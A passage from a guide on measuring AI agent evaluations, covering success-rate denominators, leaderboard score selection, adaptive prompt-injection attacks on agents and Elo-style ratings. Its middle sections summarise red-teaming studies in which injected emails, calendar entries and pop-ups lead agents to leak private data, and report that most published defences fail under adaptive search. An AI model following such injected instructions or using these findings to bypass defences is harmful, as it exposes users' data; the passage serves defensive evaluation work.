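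Agents that share information depend on each other more directly. Suppose 100 agents attack a system at the same time and can read each other's notes. If one finds a way in and posts it, the other 99 may follow, and the reported rate will be 100% because of one discovery. That result doesn't show that a single agent nearly always succeeds. Shared notes can also spread mistakes. If 100 agents work in ten teams of ten, and the members of a team always succeed or fail together, then 100 failures count as only ten independent failures. The upper limit on a team's success rate is then 26% rather than 3%. In such tests, the evaluator should count teams and start each one without access to what earlier teams learned.

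### What goes into the denominator

Of the 200 runs in the flag exercise, 128 did not succeed. In 80 of them, the agent worked to the end and failed. It refused in 16, ran out of time in 12, and was cut off by a crash in 10. The other 10 were runs at two exercises that were impossible to solve because the flag was missing. The success rate is 36% of all runs, 40% without the crashes and the impossible exercises, 44% if the evaluator also excludes refusals, and 47% if the evaluator excludes timeouts as well.

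Excluding crashed runs can inflate the success rate, because some crashes happen because of what the agent did, and these are more likely in runs that were going badly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses each run's records to identify and exclude crashes that are the harness's fault, such as those caused by a dead test environment or exhausted credit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Under the strictest limits, the system killed any run that went over its memory allowance even for a moment, and the rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8%. Tripling the allowance cut it to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping the crashed runs from the strict test would therefore have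 removed mostly failures and made the reported success rate too high.

The success rate was six points higher with no limits than under the strict ones. Beyond three times the original allowance, extra memory made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the evaluators document and match their configurations. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, where most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceeded their limit on output text.

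Whether refusals belong in the denominator depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator wants to know what the model would do for a customer, refusals should be counted. If the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for someone who had found a way around its refusals, the 16 refused runs don't show this, and 36% is too low. In a test where the agent is the target, refusing the attacker's instructions is the outcome the defender wants. Timeouts count as failures if the time limit is part of the claim. The evaluator should identify impossible tasks by inspecting the tasks, then remove them for every agent. The evaluator also has to decide whether to fail runs in which the agent cheated, accept them or leave them out.

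Exclusions have a stronger effect on pass^k. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, calculates pass^k only over cases that received a gradeable verdict in every attempt. If 2% of attempts were ungradeable at random, a test with five attempts per case would exclude about 10% of its cases. Ungradeable attempts are probably not random, since cases that confuse the agent are more likely to end without a clear verdict. Excluding these cases makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

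The denominator can change even while a leaderboard is running. In October 2026, the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, a website that ranks AI models, announced a new definition for one of its agent scores, which concerns how reliably a model uses the command line. The score became the number of failed commands per command issued, so a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. Many models changed position although their behaviour had not.

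### Human help, budgets and cost

A person who supervises a run may restart it, correct a typing error or point out the right machine to attack. Suppose the agent succeeded in 72 of 200 runs, but someone gave it a hint in 20 of those 72. It might have succeeded in some of those 20 without the hint, so its unaided success rate is between 26% (52 of 200) and 36% (72 of 200), as long as no hint caused a failure in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. To narrow that range, the evaluator would have to repeat the runs with nobody helping the agent.

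Budgets affect comparisons much as the number of tries does. Suppose the steady agent costs $2 a run, and a more capable agent costs $10 a run and succeeds half the time on every task. The more capable agent has the higher single-run rate, 50% to 20%. But with $10 per task, the steady agent gets five tries and solves 67% of tasks. This assumes that someone can recognise the successful run at no cost, which is often true for an attack but rarely for a legal memo. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries are a poor remedy for long tasks, where each attempt uses a lot of time and computing power.

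Limits on time or text can also turn small differences in efficiency into large differences in accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues report this effect when a timeout interrupts many of the runs, since a slightly faster agent finishes just before the cutoff. When scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, as in the 50-million-token cybersecurity study, the highest measured rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

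### Choosing which score to publish

A developer usually chooses which result to publish from several sets of runs, made with different versions of the model, scaffolds or harnesses. Suppose the developer tries ten scaffolds on the forty flag exercises, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 45% on each exercise. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring scaffold should score about 57%, although it is no better than the other nine. The expected highest score is 49% with two scaffolds and 63% with fifty.

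Reporting only the best of several runs inflates the score less on larger benchmarks, but it still inflates it. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten identical repetitions with one scaffold, and its best score was 26.4%. Publishing only the best score would have added 2.5 points, about the size of many claimed improvements.

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers identified 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several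 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

To see what selection might be worth, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the practice and found that the best of 20 variants would score about 50 points above a single entry. (A summary in the same paper puts the gain at 100 points from only 10 variants, which can't be right if 20 variants gain 50.)

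In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators replied that the two copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. The policy that LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, had published the year before allowed any company to test as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. The operators estimated that selection added about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixed chance with real differences between variants, and that choosing a better variant does not make its score misleading.

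That objection is sound, and it explains most of the gap between the estimates. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies that the simulated scores had a standard deviation of about 27. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5. But the operators can't answer the complaint by pointing to noise, because selecting the best-scoring variant takes advantage of noise. The intervals on the two identical copies were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points, more than the gap that contained four models.

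New votes remove this gain if the site gives them enough weight, just as a developer can get an unbiased score for the best of ten scaffolds by running it again and reporting only the new runs. New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one released to the public. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They promised to add the public version and to change their policy, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025).

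The rules are now more explicit. LMArena's September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* openly allows companies to test several variants and marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that if a model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but Arena did neither. It still shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the company, so a reader cannot find out how many variants a published score was chosen from.

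Agent benchmarks offer the same opportunity through the choice of scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and scaffold, so readers can at least see which scaffold produced each score. In attack tests, evaluators have a good reason to look for the highest score, because a defender needs to know about the strongest attack. The evaluator should then measure that attack again in fresh runs, preferably on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

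### The counts a report should state

A reader can recalculate most of the rates in this section from a few counts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, which shows the agent's consistency better than a single pass^k. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. The table combines these with the other counts that can change the headline success rate. It uses the flag exercise as an example, and its entries are invented.

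| What to state | Flag exercise |
|---|---|
| Tasks, groups of related tasks, runs per task | 40 exercises, all unrelated; 5 runs each |
| Outcome of every run | 72 successes, 80 failures, 16 refusals, 12 timeouts, 10 crashes, 10 runs at impossible exercises |
| Runs that broke the rules, and how they were scored | None found |
| Tasks solved always, sometimes, never | 4, 20, 16 |
| Rule behind the headline rate | Successes divided by all runs: 36% |
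| Basis of the confidence interval | Variation between the 40 exercises, not the 200 runs |
| Successes with human help | 20 of 72 |
| Information shared between runs | None |
| Limits per run, and total cost | 2 million tokens and one hour; $400, or $5.56 per success |
| Versions, scaffolds and harnesses tried | 3 scaffolds; the best one run again, with only the new runs reported |

For an attack test, the evaluator should also report the number of attack goals and the number of tries at each, including tries that a scoring model discarded before the judge saw them. Readers can't learn how an attack works from these counts, so an evaluator can publish them even when the tasks and transcripts must stay secret.

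## Attack success rates when the attacker adapts

In CAISI's hijacking experiment, attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than ready-made ones. A low success rate for the attacks tested is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist other attacks.

A defender would like to know the highest rate that any attack could reach. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, then

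vulnerability = the largest s(a) among all attacks open to the attacker

measured rate = the largest s(a) among the attacks tried

Apart from chance and grading errors, the measured success rate can't be higher than the system's true vulnerability, but it can be much lower. A high rate therefore shows that the system is weak, while a low one may mean that the system is strong or that the attacker searched poorly for attacks that work. A poor search is most likely with a *fixed attacker*, who uses attacks written beforehand without regard to the defence. An *adaptive attacker* changes method after learning how the defence works or responds.

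### The threat model

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, which determines the attacks available. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full one for tests of Google's Gemini. The attacker's goal is to make Gemini send out a private detail, such as the user's passport number, through an email or calendar tool. The attacker may know what the user will ask but doesn't know the private detail, and can control only text that Gemini will retrieve, such as an incoming email. While preparing this text, the attacker can query Gemini many times and sees either its output alone or also the probabilities behind that output. The finished text must work in conversations the attacker has never seen.

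Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much several of these conditions matter. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination on 21 simulated tasks, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started afresh each time. When the researchers scored only the first round, the attackers' success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the rounds ran out. (The version that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

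Extra tries alone don't explain the rise. On three of the tasks, the researchers gave every attacker 15 tries but gave only some of them a record of their past attempts and the defender's replies. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests (36%), and attackers without it won none of 36. The true success rate without the record could still be nearly 10%, but that is far below 36%. Letting the defender remember earlier rounds had the opposite effect, cutting the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% in another set of contests.

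The choice of attacker mattered more than the choice of defender. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as an attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, although some of that gap may reflect a model declining to write attacks. Changing the attacker's goal could even reverse the ranking of defenders. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, the defending Opus gave away an earlier user's password in 38 of 60 contests, and Gemini did so in 12. When the goal was to get a research paper accepted with a forged instruction, Gemini gave in 47 times and Opus never did. The goal also needs a precise definition, because counting every appearance of a protected string as a success, even inside refusals, would have helped raise the total from 108 to 152.

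### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Researchers met the same problem earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven worked mainly by denying the attacker's algorithm a useful signal, and attacks adjusted for this overcame six of them completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues overcame thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

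In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences that aim to protect language models from jailbreaking and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the attack method most likely to beat it. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates of more than 90% against most of the twelve.

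Three of the defences train the model on known attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, they succeeded every time. They also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an automatically optimised prompt. Data Sentinel checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attackers evaded this check every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

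The other seven are additions to an existing agent. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions. The remaining four are detectors that flag suspicious text. The table shows their results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column comes from the full set of ordinary tasks.

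| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
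| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. MELON did as well as PIGuard against the fixed attack but was nearly as weak as the other defenses against the adaptive one.

The adaptive search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, succeeding in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one of the seven defences. The rates above 90% came from models that were easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting, which had the 47% rate, appears to offer real protection, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal from run to run.

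The twelve defences are not a fair sample of all defences either. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Still, because the study left them out, it doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

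The attackers had generous but limited resources. The adaptive search could make 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 or 200. Another method trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries on each sample. Attackers facing a detector could see its confidence score. Only one method needed access to the model's internal workings, and the team used it only on RPO. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, attacks beat the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design and code.

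### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text, but they didn't know whether a defence was present. Together, they defeated every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

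The share of submissions that succeeded gives a very different impression. Against MELON, it was at most 2.4% for every model. This measure can also make a defence look harmful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The rise may instead come from the contest's rules, which rewarded short texts. People who had found a text that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, so each success could lead to several more.

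A larger contest shows the same gap between success per attempt and success per goal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, of which a little over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But when the organisers replayed a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke their rules on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. So a success rate of 3% per attack can come from agents that almost always eventually break their rules under repeated attack. The replay also shows that a fixed set of attacks can be a hard test if skilled people wrote the attacks and they are still new.

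### When adapting doesn't help

Adaptive attacks do not always succeed more often than fixed ones. In Google's study, Shi and colleagues tried three automated attack methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. For the fixed attacks, they developed texts against the undefended model and then switched the defence on. For the adaptive attacks, they developed the texts with the defence already running. The adaptive attack did better in 15 of the 24 combinations, equally well in one and worse in eight. In two of those eight, the difference was a single conversation out of 500. The other six differences were large, and all occurred with paraphrasing, the filter for unnatural text or one of the classifiers. The table gives the best result among the three methods.

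| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing of retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks for an attack itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text and the reply | 68.2% | 14.8% |
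| Classifier that sees the user's request and the reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks beat the classifier that sees the retrieved text 14.8% of the time, but older attacks beat it 68.2% of the time, so an evaluator who ran only the adaptive attacks would have underestimated its vulnerability. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gives the attacker's search a poor signal without making the model any safer, as Athalye and colleagues had found in image classifiers. Since a real attacker can use both older and adaptive attacks, evaluators should report the higher of the two rates for each defence.

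Two defences did well against both kinds of attack. The best attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against the warning and 3.0% of the time against the classifier that sees the user's request. All these tests involved one task, stealing a passport number through a calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think that both defences may be fitted to attacks that need only one extra action. The warning could also hinder users who want the agent to share private data with someone they trust.

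Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email test and 94.6% in the calendar test. Adaptation accounts for only part of that difference, because the 18% is an average over many texts and several tools, while the higher figures are for the best text on one task. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overrated the model if they had stopped at 18%. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered the success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%.

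### Web agents and the choice of fixed attacks

A weak fixed attack makes adaptation look more important than it is. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for web-browsing agents against deceptive pop-ups. They counted an agent as compromised only if it completed the attacker's final action, such as downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked, but not its weights, and had ten rounds to revise each page. Zhang and colleagues then scored the chosen page in three new runs, so a lucky result during those rounds didn't count.

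SnapGuard is a detector that inspects screenshots. When attacks used adaptive pages instead of fixed ones, the compromise rate with SnapGuard in place rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that read a page's code as well as screenshots, and from 24.3% to 78.3% for agents that see only screenshots. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a single check that reacted to the look of the fixed pages, so the low compromise rate on those pages was partly an accident.

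Across all 21 combinations of defence and agent type, the adaptive attacks had an average success rate of about 92%. Adaptation contributed little to that average, since it raised the rate by more than eight points in only four combinations, and most of the others were already at 87% or higher with the fixed pages. Several of the same defences had compromise rates near zero against older pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose, but innocent-looking fixed pop-ups were enough to defeat most of the defences. The agents in the main tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

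Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate fell from about 90% to zero. They report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the zero was measured only against fixed attacks. For the agents that read page code, retraining also raised the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups of the same design from 1.1% to 76.7%.

### Access that real attackers may lack

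Defenders can fairly object that a test attacker often has advantages a criminal wouldn't. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without the released product's guardrails. They also assumed that there were no query rate limits or monitoring, and that the agent would retrieve the malicious text. Jain and colleagues told their attackers how each attempt had scored. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way good encryption is.

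That standard is right for a developer who claims to have solved prompt injection, but it is too strict for a company deciding whether to install a detector, since making attacks slower and more expensive also prevents some of them. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer of defense.

The objection is weaker where the attacks took few resources. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 46 queries or fewer, whatever the defence. Zhang and colleagues limited their attack to ten rounds. Shi and colleagues estimated that a highly successful attack text against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce. Secrecy also did little to protect MELON, since attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time.

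Limits on queries help only if they apply where the attacker practises. In Google's calendar test, the best attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop, after which one calendar entry per victim was enough. Someone who can rehearse on their own account doesn't need repeated tries at the victim's. Jain and colleagues tested a form of rehearsal by replaying attack sequences that had already worked. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against other models, so access to the same target helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues found much better transfer, with compromise rates of 84% to 95% on two models the attacker had never queried, but their pages had needed little adapting. The defenders' objection is therefore strongest for a private system that outsiders can't buy or copy, and weakest for a product anyone can sign up for.

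### Success against effort

Instead of choosing one query budget, evaluators can report a curve, S(q), the share of attack goals reached within q queries. Readers can then look up S(20) if they expect an attacker to manage 20 queries, or a higher q for a better-equipped attacker. If the tries were independent repeats, S(q) would equal pass@k with k = q. An attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than that.

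The same graph should also show the curve for the undefended system. A defence that only delays attackers moves the curve to the right, and one that makes some goals unreachable lowers the level at which it flattens out. In the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries only from 13 to 14 and lowered the final success rate only from 100% to 99%. PIGuard raised the median to 46 and lowered the final rate to 71%.

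A median can't replace the curve, because it usually leaves out the attacks that never succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues give a median of 73.5 queries. But the search failed in 53% of those scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800 queries, the search's limit. The level at which a curve flattens may also reflect the attack method rather than the system. On the 29 shared scenarios, the automated search stalled at a 69% success rate, while people reached 100%.

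The unit on the horizontal axis should suit the attacker. A query takes a program almost no time but takes a person several minutes, so a curve for human attackers is more useful in hours or money. If the attacker can practise first, the evaluator should count practice queries separately from attempts on the real victim. A bank that locks an account after three failures limits attempts on the victim, but it can't limit how long the attacker practises elsewhere.

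## Win rates and ratings when agents play each other

A *win rate* is the share of games an agent wins, usually counting a draw as half a win. It depends on the opponents, so readers can't compare the win rates of two agents that faced different opponents. Rating systems are meant to solve this by giving each agent a number and predicting the result of each match from the difference between the two agents' numbers.

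### From wins to ratings

Most rating systems rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each player i has a strength θ_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i) / 400))

The 400 in the Elo formula only sets the scale, on which a lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, 200 points predicts 76% and 400 points predicts 91%. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change these predictions, so a rating of 1,300 can't be interpreted without knowing who else is in the pool and where the evaluator put the zero.

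The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, estimates these strengths one game at a time. After each game, both players' ratings change according to

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 20, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 had a predicted result of 0.24, so the winner gains 15.2 points and the loser drops by the same amount.

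Chess ratings are updated over time because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so leaderboards for AI models usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the games at once. The order of the games then has no effect on the results, which are still called Elo ratings.

### Cycles and copies

A single rating per player can't represent a cycle. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, each agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating and the predicted win rate for every match is 50%. Each prediction is off by 30 percentage points, and collecting more games won't reduce the error.

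Now suppose somebody enters an exact copy of B. Agent A plays B, the copy and C equally often, and its average win rate is (80% + 80% + 20%) / 3, or 60%.

| | Win rate before the copy | Win rate after the copy | New Elo rating, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | +53 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 40% | −53 |

A has risen to first place even though its play hasn't changed. The new ratings also predict that A will beat C 65% of the time, although C still wins 80% of their games. A company that enters many similar variants of one model changes the pool in much the same way. This effect is separate from the advantage the company gains by publishing only the best variant.

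Uneven matchmaking also distorts ratings. If A and C, two of the three original agents, meet only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fit puts A 174 points above B and B 174 points above C. It then predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that the ratings rank players by average win rate when every pair is equally likely to meet. With arbitrary matchmaking, the order can be wrong even if there are no cycles and the number of games is unlimited.

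### Nash averaging

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It treats the evaluation itself as a game. Two imaginary players each choose an agent to field, or a mixture of agents, and each wants its choice to win. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mixture alone. An agent's Nash average is its expected result against the equilibrium mixture, instead of against everyone who happened to enter. (The original method works with log-odds rather than win rates, but the steps are the same.)

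In the cycle, the equilibrium mixture fields A, B and C a third of the time each. When the copy of B joins, B and its copy share B's third. Any split between them would be an equilibrium, so the method picks the most even one, a sixth each. A's expected result, counting a match against itself as 50%, is

⅓ × 50% + ⅙ × 80% + ⅙ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 50%

just as it was before the copy joined. A hundred copies of B would make no difference either.

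The equilibrium that provides this protection can, however, depend on very small differences in win rates. If a new agent D beats A, B and C 51% of the time each, the equilibrium mixture consists of D alone, because no other agent wins more than half its games against D. If D instead wins 49% of those games, the mixture excludes it. A weak agent E that wins 45% of its games against D and 10% against each of the other three would have a Nash average of 45% in the first case and 10% in the second. An evaluator would need nearly 10,000 games against each opponent for the 95% interval around D's 51% to exclude 50%. Nash averaging also can't rank the agents within the mixture, since they all get the same score.

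Equilibrium-based ratings are also harder to use outside two-player games with opposite interests. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out that equilibria of other games are hard to compute in the worst case, and that one game may have several. Comparing chatbots requires at least three players, because the prompt matters as well as the two models. In their version, one player picks a model, a second picks a challenger, and a third picks the prompt and scores higher when the two models' answers differ more in quality. To select a single equilibrium, they use a measure of variety that ignores duplicates. A Gemini model judged the answers in their tests and may have favoured its own family, so they warn against treating the resulting ratings as an objective ranking.

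### How well Elo works in practice

Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers optimise for Elo ratings. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several unrelated skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. At every step, the simulation added whichever candidate model would get the highest rating. Across 32 trials, the models became steadily more specialised in the skills that the first prompts happened to over-represent. Adding prompts that separated the existing models well, a common way to build a benchmark, made the specialisation worse. Under the equilibrium ratings, the models kept a broader range of skills. The simulation shows how redundant prompts could mislead developers, but not how much they have done so in practice.

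Tang and colleagues view Elo more favourably, based on records of real contests. They tested whether the Bradley–Terry model held for eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it for all eight. They then compared how well several systems predicted the next result. The table gives five of the eight comparisons. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693. The vector model gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The last method predicts each match from past results between those two players alone.

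| Contest | Games per player | Elo | Vector model | Past results of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone (types of card deck) | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo did better than the vector model in five of the eight contests, and either Elo or a close relative was the best of all in seven. Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a system's total error into the error that would remain even with the best possible ratings, because the model is wrong, and the error from estimating the ratings with limited data. Elo has more of the first kind but less of the second, which matters more when there are few games per player. They prove that Elo's average estimation error shrinks at least as fast as the square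 root of N/T, where N is the number of players and T the number of games. In Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck played thousands of games each, the vector model did better.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tang and colleagues test predictions of the next game in the same stream of matches, which even a slightly wrong model can make very well. Copies and redundant prompts mislead a reader who takes the rating as a measure of skill that would hold in a different pool. Chatbot Arena's ratings could predict the next vote well and still favor models that do well on the kind of prompt its visitors send most often.

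*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for Elo as a practical tool. It compares methods for ranking agents over many tasks when the evaluator chooses which scores to collect next. Elo reliably reduced ranking errors as the data grew. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, searches for the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings on individual tasks. It did about as well as Elo on artificial data and much better on real results from Atari video games.

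### What a single rating leaves out

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, reports the largest recent set of games between language models, with 147,015 matches among 39 models across ten games. To get one rating per model, the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model that gives every game the same total weight, however many matches it contributed. They can also play a pairing in both orders from the same starting conditions, because the order often matters. For example, in Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 matches.

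Their scheduler stops pairing two models once the results make it sufficiently certain which is stronger, and they estimate that this saved 61.7% of the matches. Such uneven matchmaking can distort ratings, as the example with A and C showed. To check for this, they replayed the scheduler on a chess tournament in which 18 models had all played each other. It used 1,462 of the 6,120 matches, put 1.1% of the pairs in the wrong order, and always produced the same top five. This is good evidence that the scheduler largely preserves the ranking in chess, but they did not run this check on real matches of poker or bargaining, where cycles may be more common.

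A combined rating can hide large differences between games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which predicts an almost even contest. But Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker, by 118 to 82, and at bargaining. Combining games also narrows the gaps between models. In the later ratings of all 39 models, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which predicts a 59% win rate for Carbon, whereas their chess ratings alone predict 83%.

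The researchers' 95% intervals are only about seven points either way, but they cover just the chance variation in the matches played, not the choice of opponents, games or weights. With each of six other ways of combining the games, roughly 20 to 30 of the 741 pairs of models switched order, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

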